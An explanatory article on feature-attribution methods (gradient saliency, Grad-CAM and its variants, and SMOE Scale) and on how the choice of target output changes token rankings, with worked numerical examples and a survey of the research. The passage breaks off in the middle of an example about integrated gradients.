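# Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and the ranking of input tokens by influence

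## What a saliency map shows and what it means to rank tokens

A saliency map gives each part of a model's input a score that estimates how much that part influenced a particular output. For an image, the parts are pixels or regions, and people usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. For text, the parts are words or fragments of words, and the scores appear as lighter or darker shading on the words. Researchers also call the technique feature attribution, input salience or, for text, highlight explanation. The scores apply to one prediction on one input. Sorting them from highest to lowest ranks the parts by estimated influence, and people often use only this ranking.

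Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative labels this one negative: "The cast tries hard but the film is unwatchable. 3 out of 10." The model may have relied on something other than "unwatchable", the word most people would say mattered. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which review classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model, learned largely to ignore the text of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". For such a classifier, a good ranking would put the rating at the top and "unwatchable" well below it.

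### From text to score and back

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Common words are kept whole and other words are split into pieces, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token at the first layer.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position in two steps. In the attention step, each position gathers a weighted mix of information from other positions, using what are called attention weights, and adds it to its own vector. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the feedforward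 step, a small network processes each position's vector separately and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the model computes logits, which are raw scores, one for each class or possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If our review gets a logit of 2.1 for "negative" and −1.3 for "positive", the probabilities are about 97% and 3%.

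The mixing between positions makes it harder to rank tokens. A few layers in, the vector at the position of "film" also carries information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that after the first layer, a position's own token accounted for a median of only 30.6% of its vector, though it was generally still the largest single contributor. From the third layer on, the mixing was strong. A score computed for the eighth position halfway up the model therefore partly reflects other tokens. For this reason, many methods go back to the embeddings, where each vector still belongs to one token.

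A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass works through the same calculations in reverse, from one chosen output number, called the target, to the embeddings. Here the target is the "negative" logit. The backward pass gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the target changes as each number in the embeddings changes. If the gradient for some number is 0.4, raising that number by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.004. One backward pass gives the gradients for every token, however long the text is.

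### Three meanings of influence

"Which words mattered?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about sensitivity (how much the target would change if we slightly changed the numbers representing a token), contribution (how much of the score came from that token), or necessity (what would happen to the output without it). People often switch between these meanings, and the answers can conflict even in a model with two inputs and no hidden layers.

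Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that one can work by hand. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, with w1 = 1.05 and w2 = 10.

The investor puts $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, so f = 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000. The gradient for each input is its weight, 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so f is nearly ten times as sensitive to x2 as to x1, and x2 ranks first. The contribution of each input is its weight times its value, 105,000 for x1 and 10,000 for x2, so x1 ranks first by contribution, by about the same factor. Both rankings are correct. The investor needs the gradients to decide where to put the next dollar and the products to see where the $115,000 came from.

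Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) make the same distinction for images in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. For a network that detects cars, they write, sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than what makes it a car.

The arithmetic changes a little for text because each token is a vector, and so is its gradient. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) gives the usual formulas. The length of the gradient vector measures sensitivity. The dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding (the sum of the products of their matching entries) estimates contribution. The removal score is the target with the token minus the target without it. Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for contribution, but the literature mostly uses it for any of these scores. Sensitivity is odd in text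 because a slightly changed embedding generally matches no token in the vocabulary.

In the investment model, taking away x1 costs exactly $105,000, so necessity and contribution agree. Ancona and colleagues prove that the contribution methods they study, along with removing one input at a time, all give the same scores when a model behaves linearly. Language models mostly do not. Imagine a review with two damning words, either of which is enough for the full score:

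f = min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 = x2 = 1 because both words are present.

Deleting either word leaves f at 1, so neither word is necessary. Lowering either input to 0.99 also leaves f at 1, so the sensitivity to each is zero. But deleting both words takes f to 0, so the score came from the pair, and an even split would credit each word with 0.5. Someone who looked only at single deletions would conclude that neither word affected the answer.

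A single importance score tends to blur necessity and sufficiency together. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) explain that calling a token important can mean that changing it would change the prediction (necessity), or that the prediction will hold as long as the token stays (sufficiency). Their example is a hate speech detector and the sentence "I hate women". In a good detector, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women should not set the detector off. If a faulty detector flags every mention of women, the token's high sufficiency reveals the fault.

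There is a more basic reason why no method produces the one correct set of scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that an input with d parts has d unknown scores but only one prediction to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to the right total. Each method therefore has to add its own conditions. Separate scores for each token also can't show that two tokens matter as a pair. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence, and a score for either occurrence alone can't express that match.

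The disagreements can be large in practice. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to one BERT classifier and one short film review. The token "eastwood" received the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from both LIME and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, and a middling score from a method that averages gradients. LIME masks random subsets of tokens and fits a simple model to the results. Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things, and some may be error. A developer can't tell which from the highlights alone.

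### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Many papers had conflated the two. In the film review, a ranking headed by "unwatchable" is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model in fact relied on "3 out of 10".

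Someone debugging a model needs faithfulness above all, because the faults worth finding are the places where the model departs from what a sensible reader would do. A method that favours sensible-looking words will hide those faults. Bastings and Filippova make this argument for model developers in general. Jacovi and Goldberg add a case with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome.

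People cannot check faithfulness by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though every highlight would be false. Sun treats this kind of helpfulness as a third quality, utility.

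An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it has to simplify. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Answering this requires tests on the model itself, such as deleting the top-ranked tokens and measuring how the output changes.

### The steps of the job

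Ranking tokens takes five steps. The analyst first chooses a target, such as the "negative" logit, and then scores every token for its influence on that target. Next, the analyst combines the scores of word pieces, so that "un", "watch" and "able" become one entry, and tests whether the ranking reflects what the model relied on. The last step is to select the top tokens for the intended use.

The same steps apply to a model that writes text, except that the target comes from one or more of the tokens it wrote, and the candidates are all the tokens before them, including the model's own earlier output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) notes that a common approach is to remove preceding tokens and measure the effect directly, which takes a lot of computation.

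*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a gradient-based version that takes less compute. In one case study, a developer has prompted a model to recommend dishes, and it tells a user who can't eat eggs that quiche might be worth trying. The developer selects this recommendation as the target and adds up token scores by sentence. A line from one of the prompt's worked examples stands out. It notes that onion soup contains onions, which the example's diner dislikes, but the next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying error. The developer corrects the error and runs the model again. The rerun matters because, as Tenney and colleagues concede, most such methods do not causally predict what a model will do. They also warn that summing scores can make long passages look more important than they are, though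 they saw little sign of this in their own use.

### Where the method came from

This way of ranking tokens comes directly from a method for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) set out to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score for a class. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they ran one backward pass from the class's logit to the pixels and kept, for each pixel, the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. The resulting map measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Grad-CAM, now the best-known method for images, came later and uses gradients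 at an inner layer of the network.

Researchers applied saliency maps to text within months. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, scored the words of film reviews by the size of the gradient and ranked whole sentences in a similar way. Later that year, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, wrote the score explicitly as a dot product of gradient and embedding. They kept only the top 20% of sentences in each review and gave them to a separate, simpler classifier. It classified 82.84% of reviews correctly, against 83.04% with the full reviews and 73.20% with sentences picked at random. The ranking had clearly found the sentences that carry opinion. It is less clear whether these were the sentences the original network relied on, since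 the test used a different model.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed gradients for three sentiment models. On "I hate the movie", all three gave "hate" a high score. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest model's high scores all fell on the second clause, and "I hate the movie" got almost nothing. But that model had labelled the whole sentence very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone, so it must have relied on the first clause. Their explanation was that a gradient only roughly approximates what each word contributes, and may not be enough when the model is highly nonlinear.

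## How Grad-CAM and SMOE Scale score the parts of an image

Raw gradients are also a weak guide to what matters in an image. A map of pixel gradients tends to look like white noise, and maps for two different classes in the same picture can be almost identical. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by stopping the backward pass at a layer where the network has already turned pixels into larger patterns, and scoring coarse regions there instead of single pixels. SMOE Scale (2019) uses no gradients and computes its scores from numbers the forward pass already produces.

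### Feature maps and class activation mapping

Both methods were designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The results for one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Large values mark the places where the pattern that the filter detects occurs. The pattern might be an edge in an early layer and an ear or a wheel in a late one.

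The grids shrink deeper in the network. ResNet-50, a common network with 50 layers, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into maps of 112 by 112 cells, then 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. Each cell in the last maps therefore summarises a large patch of the picture.

Grad-CAM grew out of an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works on networks that end in a particular way. The network averages each of its last feature maps down to one number, and the logit for a class is a weighted sum of those averages:

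logit = w1 · average(map 1) + w2 · average(map 2) + …

Because this calculation involves only multiplying and adding, summing the weighted maps cell by cell and then averaging gives the same logit as averaging first. The summed grid, before averaging, is the class activation map. Each cell shows how much that position contributed to the logit, and this is exact for the last layer.

Many networks do not end this way, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain them, which made them less accurate. The share of images that VGGnet misclassified rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers recovered most of that loss. The maps located objects well. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas and entered them in the ImageNet localisation test, where a network gets five guesses at an object's class and position. Their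 best network, trained without boxes, failed on 37.1% of images, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues found a way to get such maps without rebuilding the network. They let the gradient supply the weights:

1. Run the image through the network and take the logit of one class as the target.
2. Run the backward pass from that logit to the last convolutional layer, which gives a gradient for every cell of every feature map.
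3. Average the gradients within each map. The result is that map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together, cell by cell.
5. Replace negative totals with zero, then enlarge the grid to the size of the picture.

In symbols, with Z cells in each map and A_k(i, j) for the value of map k at row i and column j:

weight_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂logit/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all cells

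heatmap = ReLU(Σ weight_k · A_k), summed over all maps

Consider a tiny network whose last layer has two maps of three cells each. The maps are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). Suppose the backward pass gives gradients of (0.9, 0.6, 0) for the first map and (−0.3, −0.3, 0) for the second. The averages are 0.5 and −0.2, so:

0.5 × (2, 0, 1) = (1.0, 0, 0.5)

−0.2 × (0, 3, 1) = (0, −0.6, −0.2)

total = (1.0, −0.6, 0.3)

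heatmap = (1.0, 0, 0.3)

If the class is "cat", the first map might respond to whiskers and the second to floppy ears. The left cell is then the strongest evidence for a cat. The middle cell is evidence against a cat, but the heatmap leaves it blank, as it would a patch of empty wall.

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to show only what supports the chosen class, and they thought negative cells probably belonged to other objects. In a test of finding objects in ImageNet images, boxes drawn from the maps were wrong for 59.65% of images with this step and 74.98% without it. Reversing the sign of the gradients and running the same steps shows what lowered a score.

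Grad-CAM and CAM give the same heatmap on the kind of network CAM requires. In such a network, every cell of map k feeds into the logit through the same weight, w_k divided by Z, so the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it changes nothing. In this sense, Grad-CAM generalises CAM. It also works for any output that has a gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to the probability of a caption and to answers to questions about a picture.

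Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its feature maps can represent things like faces and wheels, and because it comes before the fully connected layers, which mix all positions together and discard location. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the highlighted areas matched the object less well the earlier the layer was. However, the last layer gives a coarse map. In VGG-16 the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, and in one of their examples the map missed a set of bicycles, probably because the frames were too thin.

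Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that carries only positive signals back to the pixels. For a picture labelled "tiger cat", the heatmap alone shows where the cat is, while the combined map also shows its stripes, ears and eyes. That detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly change from one class to another, so the presence of stripes in the map doesn't show that they led to the label. Guided Grad-CAM also still produces convincing pictures after researchers scramble the network's weights, so it fails a test that plain Grad-CAM passes.

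### The original evidence

Several of the 2016 experiments tested whether the maps highlight the right object. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map falls on the object named. Selvaraju and colleagues made the game harder by asking for a map for each of the network's top five guesses, some of which named objects that were not in the picture. A method could reject a guess if the map for that guess was too faint, and a correct rejection also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, a rival method that traces winning probabilities back through the network.

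The Grad-CAM paper also tested whether people could tell which class a map was about. Each map was made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph that contained exactly two, and 43 online workers chose which one it showed. The test used 90 image and category pairs, each drawn with four methods, and every map received nine answers. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Backpropagation gave people no usable information about the class, while Guided Grad-CAM gave them a moderate amount.

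In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive ratings meant a preference for VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. People could therefore identify the more accurate network from the maps alone, though Guided Backpropagation produced most of this effect without Grad-CAM.

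None of this shows that the network relied on the highlighted regions. To test that, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches in 2,510 images, recorded how far the class score fell for each patch, and compared the order of the patches with their order in the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, compared with 0.208 for CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than its rivals, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Some of the disagreement is expected, because covering a patch measures how necessary it is, while Grad-CAM comes closer to estimating how much it contributes.

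In the best-known Grad-CAM result, Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to debug a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each from an image search engine. The classifier did well on more pictures from the same search but was only 82% accurate on a separate test. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. It had learned this bias from the training pictures, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose to 90%. The new classifier's heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

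This is good evidence that the first classifier had learned gender as a shortcut, because acting on the diagnosis improved the results. But the heatmap only highlighted faces. Identifying gender as the problem also required the pattern of errors and a count of the training pictures. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with two classifiers, one trained to recognise colour and one to recognise shape. Their Grad-CAM maps for the same red ball were nearly identical, because both classifiers relied on the ball. The maps didn't show that one relied on its colour and the other on its shape.

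A heatmap for a class also doesn't show whether the network gave that class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still located both animals, though the network now gave each a probability close to zero. They presented this as a sign of robustness, but the maps would mislead someone trying to explain the airliner classification, because they look much like the maps of a network that classified the photograph correctly.

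### What averaging the gradients does

Step 3, the averaging, can make Grad-CAM highlight places that had no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified the problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and only then adds up the maps. In the three-cell example this gives:

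left: 2 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.3) = 1.8

middle: 0 × 0.6 + 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9

right: 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0

Grad-CAM gave the right cell a score of 0.3, although both of that cell's gradients are zero. It did so because it applied the first map's average weight to every cell, including the right one, even though that weight came entirely from the other two.

HiResCAM multiplies gradient by input, as in the investment example, but at an inner layer. If the network computes its logits with a single fully connected layer after the last feature maps, these products are the exact contributions, and the right cell contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin prove this only for that kind of network. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for a network like VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets average their last maps as CAM requires, so CAM, Grad-CAM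 and HiResCAM give the same result and the problem doesn't arise. Even an exact score describes a cell in the last feature maps, which combines information from a wide area of the picture.

Their experiments also show why locating the object is a poor test of an explanation. They used two networks for which HiResCAM is exact and compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. On one, a modified ResNet-34, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlines by 31.8% on average and HiResCAM's by 29.1%. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM scored better on both measures despite being less faithful, because blurring the gradients tends to spread the highlight over more of the object. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map should highlight the tracks and would therefore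 do badly in the pointing game.

The blurring can do harm in medicine. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would have given a radiologist a false reason to distrust the network.

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes a different effect of averaging. When a picture contains several dogs, Grad-CAM may highlight one and leave the others faint. In the paper's example, three feature maps have 80 cells each, and a pattern covers 15 cells of the first map, 4 of the second and 2 of the third. If the gradient is 1 wherever the pattern appears and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The map with the largest pattern dominates, even if the smaller patterns are equally good evidence for the class.

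Grad-CAM++ therefore ignores negative gradients, multiplies each remaining gradient by its own coefficient, and adds the results. In the example, coefficients of 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 would give all three maps a weight of 1. For real networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived a formula for the coefficients that still needs only one backward pass.

The Grad-CAM++ paper compares the two methods by darkening the low-scoring parts of ImageNet pictures and feeding the results back to VGG-16. The network's confidence in the original class fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the drops were 19.53% and 28.54%, although Grad-CAM's maps more often raised the network's confidence there. This test favors Grad-CAM++, because its maps tend to cover more of the object and so leave more of the picture visible. A separate study measured how plausible the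 maps were to people. In it, 13 people without knowledge of deep learning chose the map that best described the object in each of 250 pictures. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the remaining 84.23 went to "same".

The formula has very little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed the coefficients for 10,000 images and found that nearly all of them were close to 0.5. If every coefficient is about the same, the weights are proportional to the sums of the positive gradients, and in the three-map example they return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. A few coefficients were far from 0.5, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000, because the formula divides by a number that can come close to zero.

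Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the values that are changing. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of α = x. They do not dispute that Grad-CAM++ usually scores better than Grad-CAM, but they attribute the improvement to dropping the negative gradients, which can be done by adding one ReLU to the original method.

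### SMOE Scale

To compute gradients, the computer has to keep the results of the forward pass in memory and then work back through them, which can be impractical on a phone or robot, or for satellite images. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, proposed a score that requires no backward pass. They reasoned that a position in the image is probably informative if the filters respond strongly there and also unevenly, with a few responding much more than the rest.

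At each position in a layer, SMOE Scale takes the values of all the channels, x1 to xr, and their mean μ. The score is:

score = μ × average of log2(μ / xk)

The mean measures how strong the response is. The average logarithm measures how uneven it is, and it is zero when all the channels have the same value. For the values 1, 2, 1, 2:

μ = 1.5

log2(1.5 / 1) = 0.585 and log2(1.5 / 2) = −0.415

average = (0.585 − 0.415 + 0.585 − 0.415) / 4 = 0.085

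score = 1.5 × 0.085 = 0.127

Doubling all the values to 2, 4, 2, 4 doubles the score to 0.255. Adding 1 to each original value instead gives 2, 3, 2, 3 and lowers the score to 0.074, because the same difference is now smaller relative to the mean.

Zeros raise the score sharply. ReLU leaves many channels at exactly zero, where the logarithm would be infinite, so Mundhenk and colleagues add 0.000001 to each value. The values 0, 0, 0, 6 have the same mean as 1, 2, 1, 2, but their score is about 22. This suits the aim of finding sparse, strong responses, but it also makes the scores depend heavily on the size of the added number.

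#### Order equivalence

SMOE stands for "saliency map order equivalence". Two maps are order equivalent if sorting their positions by score gives the same order. They have the same most important position and the same top 10%, so anyone who needs only the ranking can use whichever map takes less computation. For example, base-2 logarithms are natural logarithms multiplied by a constant, so switching between them changes the scores but not the ranking. Applying any strictly increasing function to the finished scores also preserves the ranking.

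Mundhenk and colleagues used this idea to simplify the standard estimate of a gamma distribution's scale parameter, which normally takes several rounds of calculation. The estimate is the mean multiplied by a quantity that grows with unevenness. They replaced that quantity with the average logarithm, which also grows with unevenness, and concluded that the ranking would stay the same.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because changing one factor in a product can change how the products rank. For example, suppose one position has a mean of 10 and an average natural logarithm of 0.1, and another has a mean of 0.6 and an average natural logarithm of 2. Their simplified scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second position ranks higher, but their gamma estimates are about 1.9 and 1.8, which puts the first higher. This doesn't undermine the accuracy results, since the tests used the simplified score.

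#### From five maps to one

The method computes one map per scale, just before the network shrinks its grids, which makes five maps for ResNet-50. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges all five to the size of the picture and takes a weighted average. Early maps have fine detail but respond to much irrelevant texture, while late maps are coarser and more selective. Mundhenk and colleagues got the best results with weights of 0.18, 0.15, 0.37, 0.4 and 0.72, from the earliest scale to the latest, which they based on each scale's accuracy in earlier tests.

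Those tests compared SMOE Scale with eight other statistics that are quick to compute, using three sets of images: everyday objects, places, and cars seen from above. SMOE Scale had the highest average score, 1.40, ahead of the standard deviation at 1.36 and the plain mean at 1.11. The difference was clearest at the earliest scale, where the standard deviation did no better than a random map, often because it highlighted whole areas of mild texture.

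#### Cost and accuracy

For ResNet-50, the extra calculation for SMOE Scale is between 0.3% and 1.0% of one forward pass. Mundhenk and colleagues count a full backward pass as at least 100%, which makes their method 97 to 344 times faster than one. It is 1,456 to 5,181 times faster than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, in this case 15. These figures come from counting operations and exclude the forward pass that every method needs. With that pass included, SMOE Scale takes a little over half as much calculation as a method with one backward pass. The difference matters most when the network is already running on every frame of a video and has no time for much extra calculation. SMOE Scale uses about 117 kilobytes of memory for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

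To test how well a method ranks pixels, Mundhenk and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with the top-ranked pixels either kept or removed. If the ranking is good, the network's accuracy should be high when those pixels are kept and low when they are removed. They added up the accuracies for each case over several amounts of masking and subtracted one total from the other.

| Method | Top pixels kept | Top pixels removed | Difference |
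|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| SMOE Scale, equal weights | 3.62 | 2.46 | 1.15 |
| SMOE Scale, best weights | 3.61 | 2.31 | 1.30 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3.64 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| Gradients with squared SmoothGrad | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| SMOE Scale multiplied by Grad-CAM++ | 3.66 | 2.22 | 1.44 |

The differences don't always match the columns exactly because of rounding. The combination of SMOE Scale and Grad-CAM++ scored highest at 1.44, compared with 1.41 for gradients with squared SmoothGrad, and took a small fraction of the computation. Grad-CAM++ alone scored higher than SMOE Scale alone and accounted for most of the combined result. SMOE Scale mainly added fine detail and raised the score by 0.07. The gradient method was best at finding pixels whose removal reduced the network's performance.

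#### No class in the formula

The SMOE formula doesn't refer to a class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map whether we want to explain the "dog" score or the "cat" score. The map shows where the network was active, including activity that the last layer ignored or counted against the answer. For the film review, the equivalent would be a single ranking of tokens for both the "negative" and the "positive" logit. Such a ranking can't explain a particular prediction, however well it does in a test of which pixels carry information.

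Multiplying the SMOE Scale map by the Grad-CAM++ map makes the score depend on the class, but only at the resolution of the Grad-CAM++ map. On ResNet-50, that map is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Within a cell, the class part of the score varies only gradually, and the sharp detail comes from SMOE Scale. A crisp outline around a dog's ear is therefore no evidence that the outline mattered for "dog". In a variant, Mundhenk and colleagues subtract the Grad-CAM++ map from 1 before multiplying, which highlights areas where the network was active but which did not support the chosen class.

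### Use in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 and 2019 experiments used networks that are now old, and their scores are little guide to how either method would compare with newer methods. Grad-CAM is still widely used, especially in medical imaging. Zhao and colleagues describe it as one of the most popular methods for explaining image classifiers and list about ten extensions, two of them from 2025. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, counted 76 uses of explanation methods. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of them, and attention maps, the next most common method, for 9.

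*Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Medical Imaging* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to four convolutional networks and to a Swin Transformer, an image model built on attention.

Grad-CAM is popular among explanation methods, but many studies of medical classifiers include no explanation. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies.

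Researchers have adopted these methods faster than they have tested them. According to *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones, researchers in its field demonstrate explanations without assessing them. When they do assess them, they often measure overlap with the right object. For example, *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a third method with outlines of brain tumours and found Grad-CAM++ the most precise. That is useful for locating tumours, but it doesn't establish what the classifier relied on, for the reason Draelos and Carin gave in 2020.

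SMOE Scale is much less widely used. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* presents its combination with a CAM method as FastCAM, and the laboratory has published the code. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. SrcLog's *fastcam* page, with data up to April 2026, lists 45 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects they like, and 7 copies made by other developers.

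## Choosing the output to explain

To explain a particular prediction, which SMOE Scale cannot do, the analyst first has to choose a target, which is the output number to be explained. A classifier produces several such numbers, and a language model produces tens of thousands at every step. Changing the target can change the ranking of input tokens even when the model, the text and the scoring method stay the same.

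| Target | Formula | What a high-scoring token did |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of a class or next token c | z_c | Raised the raw score of c |
| Probability of c, or its logarithm | p_c or log p_c | Raised c relative to all its rivals |
| Difference between two logits | z_a − z_b | Favoured a over b |
| Log-probability of an answer | log p(y1) + log p(y2) + … | Made the whole text more likely |

### Logits and probabilities

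The formula for softmax is p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all classes or all tokens in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives:

log p_c = z_c − log Σ exp(z_j)

gradient of log p_c = gradient of z_c − Σ p_j · (gradient of z_j)

The last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting it removes any effect a token has equally on every logit. Such an effect doesn't matter here, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

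Take the film review again, with its 97% probability of "negative". Suppose the dot product of gradient and embedding gives these scores:

| Token | "negative" logit | "positive" logit | Difference | Log-probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| unwatchable | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.036 |

When the target is the "negative" logit, "film" ranks first, but it raises both logits by nearly the same amount and so barely affects the decision. When the target is the log-probability or the logit difference, "unwatchable" ranks first. These two targets always give the same ranking in a model with two classes, because the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the other class's probability, here 0.032.

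Choosing between a probability p_c and its logarithm matters less. The gradient of p_c is p_c times the gradient of log p_c, so switching from one to the other multiplies every token's score by the same factor and keeps the ranking the same.

Many two-class models have only one output, z, and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In that case:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) · (gradient of z)

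When scores are based on the gradient at one point, switching from the logit to the probability p multiplies them all by p(1 − p), so their ranking stays the same. At p = 0.97, every score shrinks to about 3% of its size. The ranking can change with methods such as integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, because p(1 − p) varies along the path.

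Suppose such a method samples two points, where p is 0.5 and then 0.92. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the first and about 0.07 at the second. Token A contributes 3 to the logit at the first point and 1 at the second, while token B contributes 1 and 5:

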